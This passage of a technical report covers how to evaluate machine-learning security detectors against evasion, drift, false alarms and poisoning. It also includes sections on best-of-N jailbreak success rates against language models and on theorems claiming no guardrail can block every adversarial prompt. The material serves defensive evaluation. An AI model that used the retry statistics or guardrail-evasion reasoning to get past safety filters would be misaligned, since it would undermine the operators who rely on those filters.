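Pierazzi and colleagues then built an attack that copies working pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. In experiments on 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, the attack evaded the Android malware classifier DREBIN and a version of it hardened against attack. Producing one evasive app took a few minutes on average.

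In a security task, the attack has to produce working files or valid traffic. The tester has to pass these through the real feature extraction and count only those that still do harm. A list of permitted edits limits the attacker, instead of a maximum distance from the original input.

Feature-space tests are still useful. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects impose on the features. A certificate covering every feature change that a real object could produce would therefore also rule out problem-space attacks. A certificate covering only small feature changes isn't enough, because adding code to an app can change its features much more.

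Hardening a model against one kind of attack may not protect it against another. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) trained a malware classifier on feature-space attacks and then tested it with an attack that edits real files. The training had no noticeable effect, even with four times the attack budget. The realistic attack changed the features in directions the model had not learned to resist.

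### Windows malware detectors compared on the same data

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same collection of about 750,000 programs, all from 2017 or earlier. It measured each detector's speed, its resistance to attack, and its accuracy on both held-out programs from that collection and programs from 2019 to 2022.

For the attacks, Ponte and colleagues selected 5,000 programs from the test set that were not compressed or disguised, and edited them in ways that kept them working. The attacks overwrote part of a program's header or injected new content, including pieces of harmless software. Each attack searched for edits that lowered the detector's score, using at most 500 queries and no gradients. They plotted the share of attacked programs still detected against the number of bytes changed, and used the area under the curve as a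 robustness score between 0 and 1.

| Detector | What it reads | F1, programs up to 2017 | F1, programs from 2019 to 2022 | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT (decision trees) | Features designed by experts | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn (convolutional) | 100 KB of raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| NGramConv (convolutional) | 500 KB of raw bytes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| MalConv (convolutional) | 2 MB of raw bytes | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
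| ResNet18 (convolutional) | The program redrawn as a greyscale image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

On the older programs, the five detectors score within two points of each other, but their robustness scores range from 0.80 to 0.01. The two weakest attacks in the benchmark were enough to break ResNet18, a standard image architecture. Redrawing a program as an image places unrelated bytes next to each other, so a design that suits photographs has no advantage here. Ponte and colleagues did not train ResNet18 adversarially, so the result doesn't show how a hardened version would perform.

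BBDnn's good score should be treated with some caution because the network reads only 100 KB, and Ponte and colleagues point out that much of the injected content may fall outside that window. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on the part that BBDnn reads. Testers could also run a matched comparison, giving the other networks a 100 KB window, to find out whether the window or the layers made the difference.

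The benchmark also included smoothed versions of these detectors, which classify many fragments or altered copies of a program and take a vote. All six smoothed versions of BBDnn scored between 0.45 and 0.62, below the plain version's 0.79. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the injected pieces of harmless software filled many of the fragments and so decided the vote. Smoothing can certify resistance to limited changes, but some of these attacks added megabytes. Attacking the smoothed versions directly took too much computation, so they were tested only on programs optimised against other detectors. Their true robustness may therefore be lower still.

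The benchmark's overall ranking averages accuracy, stability over time, robustness and speed, but the separate scores are much more useful to an operator. ResNet18 scores 0.61 overall and a smoothed BBDnn 0.56, even though ResNet18's robustness score is 0.01 and the BBDnn's is 0.61. Leaving out speed moves that BBDnn from 22nd place to 4th.

Ponte and colleagues left out transformers because training them needed too much graphics memory, and none of the 30 detectors is a state space model. The benchmark therefore gives no direct evidence on the newest designs.

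MalConv looks more robust under weaker attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports attacks on a separately trained MalConv using 1,000 malware files that it normally detects. Appending random bytes never worked, so a tester who tried nothing else would have reported a very robust detector. Appending harmless bytes worked at most 1 percent of the time, and a header attack worked 0.1 percent of the time. Only padding chosen with white-box gradients had much effect, with a success rate of 16.8 percent for 10 KB.

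### Intrusion detectors

*X-SPUR* contains a comparison close to the one the company needs. It tested Mamba2 against a transformer on recorded traffic from a car's internal network, with parameter counts within 1 percent of each other. Mamba2 had an AUC of 0.9987 and the transformer 0.9944, where 1 is a perfect score. But the attacks in the recording were not designed to evade either detector, so the comparison doesn't show how well the two models detect attacks that are.

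*AEGIS* (2026) tested another intrusion detector built on a state space model by adding random noise to the timing between packets. The detector's F1 score was 0.991 with 5 percent noise and 0.594 with 15 percent. An intruder can vary the timing of packets without breaking a connection, so the test is realistic. But random noise is a weak attack, and timing chosen to deceive the detector could lower the score more with smaller changes. The F1 score also doesn't show whether the errors were missed intrusions or false alarms.

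The choice of attack can decide which design looks better. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) tested detectors for a common type of vehicle network. Gradient-based attacks were highly effective against neural networks and in some cases evaded them completely. Attacks that fabricated messages according to the network's protocol had a stronger effect on models built from decision trees. If the company were replacing a tree-based detector with a neural one, a test with only one of these attack types would favour one of the two detectors.

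### Testing in time order

If researchers randomly split malware or network traffic into training and test data, the model can train on examples more recent than the attacks it is tested on, an advantage no deployed detector has.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, called this temporal bias. They also described spatial bias, in which the mix of harmful and harmless samples differs from the mix in real use. They argued that published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detection were due in large part to these two biases. They proposed rules for experiments and software that applies them, which they used to re-examine three classifiers on 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

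A test in time order works like this:

1. Choose a cut-off date and train only on data from before it.
2. Set the alarm threshold on that earlier data and leave it alone.
3. Test on each later month separately, with attacks as common as they are in real use.
4. Repeat with the retraining schedule the operator intends to follow.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* reports a test under the conditions of a security task, using BODMAS, a dataset of Windows malware, and a threshold meant to give a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

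| Month | Malware caught, no retraining | False alarms, no retraining | Malware caught, monthly retraining | False alarms, monthly retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 97.8% | 0.05% |
| February 2020 | 98.6% | 0.62% | 95.9% | 0.03% |
| May 2020 | 97.6% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 0.08% |
| September 2020 | 96.2% | 0.10% | 99.5% | 0.12% |

In February 2020, the detector without retraining raised six times as many false alarms as intended, although its AUC was still 0.9986. AUC measures only how well a detector ranks samples, so it can stay high while the fixed threshold stops working. Retraining solved the false alarm problem that month but let more malware through. In November, the detector caught 97.8 percent of malware overall but only 70 percent of malware from new families, which were too rare to lower the overall figure much.

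Performance drops more over longer periods. *McNdroid* (2026) trained Android detectors, including transformers, on samples from 2013 and tested them on later years up to 2025. All results from later years were far below those from a random split, although the most distant years were not always the worst. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

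A model hardened against last year's malware may not resist attacks that start from this year's. Tests for this could copy the design of *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), which uses malware from March to May 2024 as the old data and malware from July to December as the new, leaving out June to keep the periods apart. The paper tests whether robustness gained on the old data carries over to the new, and whether hardening against one attack helps against another.

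### The pitfalls study

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked how common such mistakes were. They reviewed 30 papers from the previous ten years of four leading security conferences, with two reviewers per paper, and looked for ten pitfalls:

- Data: unrepresentative samples and wrong labels.
- Training: use of information that would not be available in practice, reliance on accidental patterns, and settings tuned on the test data.
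- Evaluation: no simple method for comparison, unsuitable performance measures, and neglect of how rare attacks are.
- Deployment: tests only in the laboratory, and an inadequate threat model.

Unrepresentative samples affected at least part of the work in 90 percent of the papers, and use of information that would be unavailable in practice did so in 73 percent. Unsuitable measures, laboratory-only tests and inadequate threat models each affected more than half. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22 percent of the pitfalls they contained. The counts cover a small selection of papers from roughly the 2010s, so they don't measure current practice.

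Arp and colleagues also showed how much a pitfall can distort a result. In one common kind of dataset, the harmless Android apps come mostly from Google's store and the malware from Chinese app markets. DREBIN detected 96.4 percent of the malware in such a dataset but 84.6 percent when all the apps came from Google's store. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to recognize where apps came from.

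In a second example, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a deep learning intrusion detector, with a simple rule based only on the number of packets in each ten-second window. On one dataset, at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, Kitsune detected 88.2 percent of the attack traffic and the simple rule detected 99.6 percent. The attack was so conspicuous that the dataset could not justify a complex model. If the company's two detectors both score 99 percent on a public dataset, it should test a similar rule before drawing conclusions from the result.

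### Base rates and deliberate false alarms

Suppose the company's detector examines a million connections a day, of which 100 are hostile. It detects 99 percent of hostile connections and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Each day it produces:

- 0.99 × 100 = 99 true alarms
- 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or 9 percent, are real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 92 hours of work a day.

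The false alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Perfect detection would add one true alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01 percent would leave 100 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be real. If the rate rose to 0.62 percent, as it did in the malware test, fewer than 2 percent of alarms would be real. Testers should therefore compare two architectures at a false alarm rate that the company's analysts can handle. For the detectors that didn't use smoothing, Ponte and colleagues set thresholds that gave 1 percent false alarms, which in this example would mean about 10,000 a day.

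An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. Suppose an intruder sends 10,000 harmless connections built to look hostile. The detector now raises about 11,100 alarms, and fewer than 1 percent are real. If the analysts can check 1,100 alarms a day and pick them at random, they will see about 10 of the 99 real ones and miss the rest, even though the detector flagged them. Analysts who tire of the alarms may also raise the threshold, which lets more intrusions through.

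Most evasion tests start with hostile inputs and try to make them look harmless, so they don't measure how easily an attacker can cause false alarms. A tester also has to start with harmless traffic and try to make it look hostile, as *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* does for vehicle networks. The useful result is the number of false alarms an attacker can cause per hour with the connections available to them. If the deployed system groups similar alarms, the test should do the same, because grouping reduces the analysts' work.

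### Presentation attacks on biometric systems

A presentation attack presents a fake to a biometric sensor, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. Presentation attack detection is the part of the system meant to detect these attacks. The international standard for testing it is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 30107-3. According to ISO (2023), the standard sets out how to assess detection and report the results, and it classifies known types of attack, but it does not standardise particular detection methods.

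Testers report two error rates, which *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) defines as follows:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one type of instrument, such as printed photographs, that the system accepts as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the system mistakes for attacks.

It is important to count each type of instrument separately. Suppose a test includes 900 printed photographs and 100 silicone masks, and the system accepts 9 of the photographs and 40 of the masks. The combined error rate is 4.9 percent, but the rate for masks is 40 percent. The formula in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) divides by the total number of attack samples, so a reader would also need the separate figures.

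Many papers also report the average of the two error rates. *Diff-IrisPAD* notes that the 2017 edition of the standard deprecated this average, though researchers still use it to compare with earlier work. An average of 10 percent could mean that the system accepts no attacks and rejects a fifth of honest users, or that it accepts a fifth of attacks and rejects no honest users.

Testers should set the threshold on data separate from the test data, as in a test in time order. *Compact Vision Models for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) chose its threshold on validation data and applied it unchanged to 1,800 images with known types of attack and 1,800 with unknown types. It also reports how many genuine users the system rejects when it accepts at most 10 percent of attacks. This figure is somewhat optimistic because its threshold comes from the test results, which an operator would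 not have in advance. Accepting 10 percent of attacks is also a weak standard if attackers can retry, because at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 41 percent of the time.

Attacks left out of training are a better test of a new architecture than attacks it was trained on. *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) used silicone masks and one other category only for testing. A small vision transformer trained from scratch did better than a convolutional ResNet18, and a pretrained transformer did better still. The study credits both the transformer design and the pretraining, but the models differ in more than their design, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

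*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, by Ngan, Grother and Hom for NIST, reports the largest public test covered here. It evaluated 82 passive algorithms, which work from the image without asking the user to do anything. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that the best ones caught most attempts and that combining several algorithms improved detection. These results come from a laboratory, and they don't cover attackers who replace the camera's video feed with a file, because that puts nothing false in front of the camera.

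### Military recognition systems

An opponent who wants to hide a vehicle from a recognition system can paint or cover it, or place objects around it, but cannot edit the image. The disguise has to work from whatever distance and angle the sensor views it. Most of the public evidence comes from academic experiments on stand-ins for military systems. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded some of this work, including *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024).

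*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) designed camouflage in a driving simulator, printed it on film and applied it to a 1:18 scale model of a vehicle. The attack succeeded 72.8 percent of the time against convolutional networks and 70.6 percent against vision transformers, across different angles, distances and surroundings. That gap is too small to favour either design. Success was lower than in the simulator, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. An attacker with a more accurate simulator might see a smaller drop, so a tester should not count the whole drop as protection.

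If these rates apply to single images, they may overstate the danger to a system that sees a vehicle many times. If an attack succeeded on 72.8 percent of images and the system took ten independent images, it would still recognise the vehicle at least once 96 percent of the time. Successive images are far from independent, so a tester has to measure the attack's success over whole approaches towards the vehicle. The test also needs a control with plain film, since any unusual covering might make a vehicle harder to recognise.

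Because radar images record reflections, *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) limited its attack to adding a few simulated reflecting points. It compared this attack, on eight networks, with attacks that alter pixels directly. The two kinds of attack have no common unit of size, so the study matched some of the pixel attacks to its own by letting them change as many pixels as contained 99 percent of the added points' energy. This is reasonable, but another choice could change how the attacks rank. For an operator, it matters more whether someone could build and place the reflectors, which only a physical test can show.

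### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Many practitioners think white-box tests are irrelevant because real attackers use simpler methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined phishing pages from a security company whose deep learning detector had been uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of the samples were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks known for decades.

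A 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector supports the same conclusion. The teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing, and needed 320 and 608 queries respectively.

The case is stronger for network intrusion detection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't access the model's gradients or easily query it, and that traffic features constrain one another. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar view and adds that many detectors keep changing.

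This evidence could miss successful attacks, however. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have excluded any page that fooled the detector completely. The incident database holds only what people noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)". A new architecture has no history of real attacks to examine, so a lack of incidents is not evidence that it is secure.

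Attackers can also exploit a weakness without the method that testers used to find it. Gradients, for example, mainly make the tester's search faster. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that an attacker without them could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. The attacks in EXE-Bench used no gradients, and they broke most of the networks that read raw bytes.

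The objection does support testing low-effort attacks first, and testing them on the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection, where an attacker has to get past several layers of filters in front of the deep learning model. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. But low-effort attacks can't replace white-box tests, which Arp and colleagues recommend wherever possible. The MalConv results show why both are needed, since only the white-box attack revealed much of a weakness.

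The company should report results separately for an intruder who guesses, one who can observe which connections get blocked, and one who has a copy of the detector. For each, it should record the intruder's working time and number of attempts as well as the success rate. Researchers rarely do this. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues collected from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

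## How much evidence is enough to deploy

Attacks, inspections and certificates all leave some doubt about the company's new intrusion detector, and at some point the company has to stop testing and decide whether to deploy it. Where failures happen by chance, the company can use statistics to work out how many tests it needs. This solves only part of the problem, because an intruder doesn't act at random.

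### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a detector has no failures in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, this result would occur only 4.9 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the rate at this confidence level is about 3/n. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

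The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the detector will face. Recent honest traffic comes close to that, so the method works for false alarms. It also works for the random seed used in training, because nobody chooses the seed to cause harm. The company retrains its detector every week with a new seed. If 59 models trained with different seeds on the same dose of poisoned data all fail to learn a backdoor, we can say with the same confidence that the chance of the next one learning it is below 5 percent.

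The method fails for intrusions. An intruder designs the connection he sends, so catching 300 recorded intrusions is little evidence that the system will catch his. He can also try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1 percent, the chance per attempt has to be about 0.01 percent, and showing that takes about 30,000 trials with no successful intrusion.

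Real attempts are rarely independent. A detector with fixed weights produces the same output for the same input, so the intruder gains nothing by repeating a blocked connection exactly and has to vary it. Once a variant gets through, he can reuse it until the company notices.

The odds can also differ between targets. Feng, Liu and colleagues studied this for jailbreaks of language models in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies from one harmful request to another and follows a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds is then roughly

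1 − cN^(−α), with c = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. One of their simulations uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average chance of 9 percent per attempt. If every request were equally easy, 100 attempts would succeed on almost all of them. With the unequal odds, the formula gives about 73 percent after 100 attempts and 89 percent after 1,000. So when the average chance is 1 percent, 63 percent is the most that 100 independent retries can achieve, though an attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

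In experiments by Feng and colleagues, one attack on the model GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. Testers who allowed only one attempt per request would have misjudged which attack was more dangerous. Feng and colleagues also used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (their introduction gives 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The prediction applies only to the attack, model and requests tested, so it doesn't account for better attacks.

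### Vassilev's theorem

More testing narrows the uncertainty but doesn't settle whether a developer could ever remove every failure. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that removing every failure is impossible for language models. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at NIST and first author on its taxonomy of attacks. The article, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that screen what users send to a language model and what the model returns.

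The argument uses three definitions:

- The operator has a policy, Π, and Γ is the set of all prompts that Π deems unacceptable and blocks.
- A checker, C, represents the guardrails. C(T, p) = 1 if the statement T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify.
- The system is secure if it withstands attacks that try to force it to depart from the policy.

Vassilev first assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. The proof then runs as follows:

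1. Γ is infinite, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt.
2. Choose a number n. For a prompt x in Γ, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so T is true for infinitely many x.
3. Write a program that goes through the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
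4. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
5. If the program ever output a prompt, that prompt would have a program far shorter than n bits, so T would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the program never outputs anything.
6. For any checker, there are therefore true statements that it cannot verify.

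Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. He concludes that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it. A second theorem extends the claim to real systems, which limit prompt length. He told NIST that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts".

### Where the argument falls short

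Steps 1 to 6 follow a well-known line of proof, but the conclusion about evasion doesn't follow from them. The checker cannot verify a statement about how far a prompt can be compressed, but a filter can block the prompt without that information. For example, a one-line filter can block every prompt containing the word "bomb", even though there are infinitely many such prompts and, for a large enough n, no checker can prove T for any of them.

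The version for prompts of limited length has another flaw. Its proof allows for the case in which short programs can output every forbidden prompt. T is then false for all of these prompts, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to verify T as satisfying the theorem, although the theorem requires a true statement. A smaller n might avoid this case, but T would still be about compression.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) credits Vassilev as an inspiration and states a similar result more clearly. The complexity of a case x is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For large n, no fixed verifier can prove that x both complies with a policy and has a complexity above n. Hasan infers that no verifier can certify every compliant case of high complexity. This doesn't follow either, because the part about complexity may be the only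 part the verifier can't prove. If a policy permitted everything, for example, a verifier could easily certify that every case complied.

Vassilev's argument about ambiguity is stronger. His examples include a request to show how people break the encryption that banks use, which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. Policies about meaning are much harder to enforce than policies about words. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study filters on a model's outputs. Assuming that the model can produce any string, they show that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output is forbidden.

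If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, a perfect filter can be used to build such an algorithm, which takes any string, searches for a prompt that makes the model produce it, and checks whether the filter blocks the string.

A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would perform a harmful action does not. Such a program might do harm only after some other computation finishes, and no algorithm can always tell whether a computation will finish. Any filter that enforces this ban completely will also block infinitely many harmless outputs. But Amer and colleagues stress that this result sets no minimum on the average error in ordinary use. They add that a perfect filter always exists if outputs have a maximum length, although it may be impractical to build.

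*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for a specially built language model, an attacker can generate harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can reject. Operators usually want a filter that needs less computation than the model, so this limit is closer to a practical problem. The proof does not show that the models people use have this weakness.

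None of these theorems determines how secure the company's detector is. Vassilev applies his to systems that hold information users must not extract by prompting, but the detector takes no prompts and has no information to withhold. A certificate can sometimes rule out every attack that stays within a fixed limit on changes to a connection.

Even for language models, a failure may exist but be impractical to find. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) calls finding the prompt "the only requirement", but the search may take more resources than the attacker has. Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method. The best evidence that people can find such prompts comes from experiments like those of Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the twelve defences they tested.

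### Continued search, updating and recovery

NIST's practical advice holds up better than the theorem. In June 2026 it recommended moving away from a "one and done" approach to security. Vassilev's alternative has three parts:

- Red teams (people who attack a system on its owner's behalf) keep looking for new adversarial prompts.
- Developers update the guardrails against each new prompt they find.
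- Operators limit the damage of a successful attack and prepare to recover quickly.

His goal is to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend. That goal also makes sense for systems without prompts, because attackers keep working after an evaluation ends.

Limiting damage can make a missed attack much less serious. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, provided it sees every action and can stop it. For example, a firewall that sees and can stop every outside connection to the company's payroll server can enforce a ban on those connections even when the detector misses an intrusion.

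### Three rules for accepting a system

A fixed threshold accepts a system if a measured figure reaches a set level, such as 95 percent of attacks caught. This rule is easy to state and check, and it works well for false alarms because the number of alarms that analysts can handle sets the limit. But the result depends on how the test is designed, so a developer can pass by using weak attacks or by allowing only one attempt per target. A developer can also train several models from different random seeds and submit one that passes. If an inadequate design has a 10 percent chance of passing with any one seed, at least one of ten models will pass about 65 percent of the time.

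A threshold on average error is especially misleading. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least ασλ, where α is the share of uses that come from an attacker (not the α of the beta distribution), σ is the attacker's chance of success and λ is the minimum loss from a success. If 100 of a million daily connections are hostile, 1 percent of those succeed and each success costs at least $20,000, the expected loss is at least $20,000 a day, yet the average error rises by only one per million connections. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state what error rate it tolerates, for what use and against which adversary.

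Under the second rule, a new system can be deployed if it is no worse than the one it replaces. This doesn't require perfection, and it takes into account the risk of keeping the old system. However, the new system only has to match the old one on the attacks in the test, so a developer can pass by choosing a weak predecessor or by using only attacks designed for the old architecture.

A rule that requires only "no significant difference" between the old and new detectors is easy to pass with a small test. Suppose the old detector catches 90 of 100 attacks and the new one catches 84. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 points better to 15 points worse, so the difference is not statistically significant, but the new detector could still be much worse. The rule should instead require the whole interval to stay above a set limit, such as a drop of 2 points. If both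 detectors really catch 90 percent, ruling out a drop that large takes about 1,700 attacks on each.

Small losses can also add up. If the company compared each week's model only with the previous week's and accepted a loss of 0.2 points each time, detection could fall by about 10 points in a year. IPA, a Japanese agency that publishes guidance on product certification, asks developers who make repeated changes to check both the latest change and the total change since the first certified version.

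The third rule requires that an attack take a minimum amount of effort, in time, skill or equipment. It comes closest of the three to NIST's goal, and it rewards designs that are hard to defeat. Its weakness is that the effort is an estimate. Inexperienced testers take longer to find an attack, which makes the system look stronger, and a new tool can suddenly make attacks easier.

The developer may also count only the effort of finding the first successful attack and ignore how easily others can reuse it. If an evasion takes 200 hours to find but works against 50 companies with the same detector, the attacker spends an average of four hours per company. Vassilev told NIST that when hackers find a vulnerability in one company's system, someone usually exploits it elsewhere soon after.

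The company can apply each rule where it works best: a fixed threshold for false alarms, a comparison with the old detector for known attacks, and a minimum level of effort required to carry out attacks that testers devise for the new design.

### Security cases

A security case is a written argument that links each claim about a system to the evidence for it. It helps because good test results may still leave out something important.

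atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024) reproduces a useful distinction from Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. Security controls are sufficient if they would counter the threats when they work as claimed, and correct if they do work as claimed. The company's detector could correctly raise an alarm for 99 percent of intrusions and still be insufficient, because nobody reads the alarms at night. Tests of the model alone would never reveal this.

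A part of the company's security case might look like this:

- Claim: an intruder cannot hide a break-in by sending more traffic afterwards.
- Argument: the detector raises the alarm before later traffic can erase the signs of the break-in from its hidden state.
- Evidence: attacks on five trained models, with ordinary traffic of the same length as a control.
- Assumption: the capture software groups traffic in the same way as it did in the test.
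- Remaining doubt: gradients shrink over long sequences, so the search may have missed an effective attack.

Writing down the assumption makes it clear that changing the capture software would undermine the claim, even if the weights stay the same. Amer and colleagues similarly want an assurance to separate proved properties from measured reliability, describe known exclusions, and identify who can respond when someone challenges its assumptions.

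The people who write a security case usually want to release the system, so they may select favourable evidence. A case should include every attack that succeeded during development, what changed as a result, and how much effort went into each attack that failed. Whoever signs off on the release can then judge whether the testers tried hard enough.

### Graded assurance

Common Criteria accounts for the effort and resources an attack requires by grading attackers. Its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) defines five categories of attack potential: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the factors for rating an attack in its guidance for the most demanding level of vulnerability analysis, including the time the attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it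 and equipment.

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer chooses a level, and the evaluator looks for weaknesses that an attacker of that level could exploit. According to FMV, the Swedish defence agency whose certification body applies the standard, level AVA_VAN.2 covers attackers with Basic potential and doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. The evaluator has to report remaining weaknesses only if exploiting them takes Enhanced-Basic potential, the next category up from Basic. A buyer who sees only that a product passed could easily overestimate how strong an attacker it can resist.

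The grades are useful for neural networks because they turn "secure" into a claim about a particular kind of attacker. The ratings are harder to transfer because smart card evaluators have long experience of how much effort an attack takes, while nobody has much experience of attacking a state space model that reads network traffic. The company can still record these five factors for every successful attack. An entry might list three weeks, one machine learning specialist, knowledge of the architecture but not the weights, 2,000 test connections and one graphics card.

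Testers also need a rule for when to stop. If they stop as soon as the detector passes, they may accept a lucky result, and if they continue until they find nothing more, they may never finish. They can instead fix the effort in advance, as in the European standard EN 17640. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) explains that the standard sets skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task. This makes evaluations easier to plan and compare. But an unfamiliar architecture may pass only because the testers spent most of their time learning how it works, so the company should budget separate time for learning. It should also extend the testing if new kinds of failure still appear in the final days.

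### A test plan for the intrusion detector

The plan below is for the small state space model that the company would train on its own traffic. The thresholds are illustrative, and the company would have to set its own based on what an intrusion would cost it, how many alarms its analysts can check and who is likely to attack it.

| Claim | Test | Evidence required | Result that blocks release | Change that forces a retest |
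|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector works on future traffic | Train on older traffic and test on later months, with a fixed alarm threshold | Monthly results for five seeds, with at least 1,700 attacks on each detector | More than 0.1% false alarms in any month, or detection possibly more than 2 points below the old detector | New weights; new data source; compression; new architecture |
| Evasion is expensive | Adaptive attacks on the whole system with valid traffic | Attempts, working hours and knowledge needed for each success; checks that the attacks work properly | An intruder who sees only which connections get blocked succeeds within 1,000 attempts or 80 hours | New weights; compression; new architecture |
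| Later traffic cannot hide an intrusion | Insert attacker-controlled traffic after early signs of an intrusion | Comparison with ordinary traffic of the same length, and with the old detector | Detection falls 5 points further than with ordinary traffic | New weights; new way of grouping traffic; new architecture |
| An intruder cannot flood the analysts | Alter harmless traffic so that it looks hostile | False alarms per day, after the system groups similar alarms | One intruder can cause more than 500 a day | New weights; new threshold; compression; new architecture |
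| Realistic poisoning does not plant a backdoor | Plant-and-measure test, with doses spread over several weeks | 59 training runs at the largest dose an intruder could insert | Any run learns the backdoor | New data source; new retraining schedule; new architecture |
| The design and code contain no hidden behaviour | Review the code and exported structure, then retrain from scratch | A stated reason for every path that skips trained layers | Any component without an explanation | New code; new export tool; compression; new architecture |
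| One connection's score does not depend on unrelated connections | Run the same traffic alone and in different batches | Comparison of scores on the real serving software | Any difference larger than rounding error | New batch size; new serving software; new architecture |

Any one of these results blocks release, however good the others are. An average could hide a serious weakness, as it did for the malware detector ResNet18, which had a respectable overall score but almost no robustness.

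The 59 clean runs in the poisoning test support a numerical limit on failures, but only for the backdoor and style of poison the testers chose. The evasion test does not support such a limit, because a better attacker might succeed in a day. If a verifier can handle the detector, a certificate would strengthen the evasion claim for small changes to a connection.

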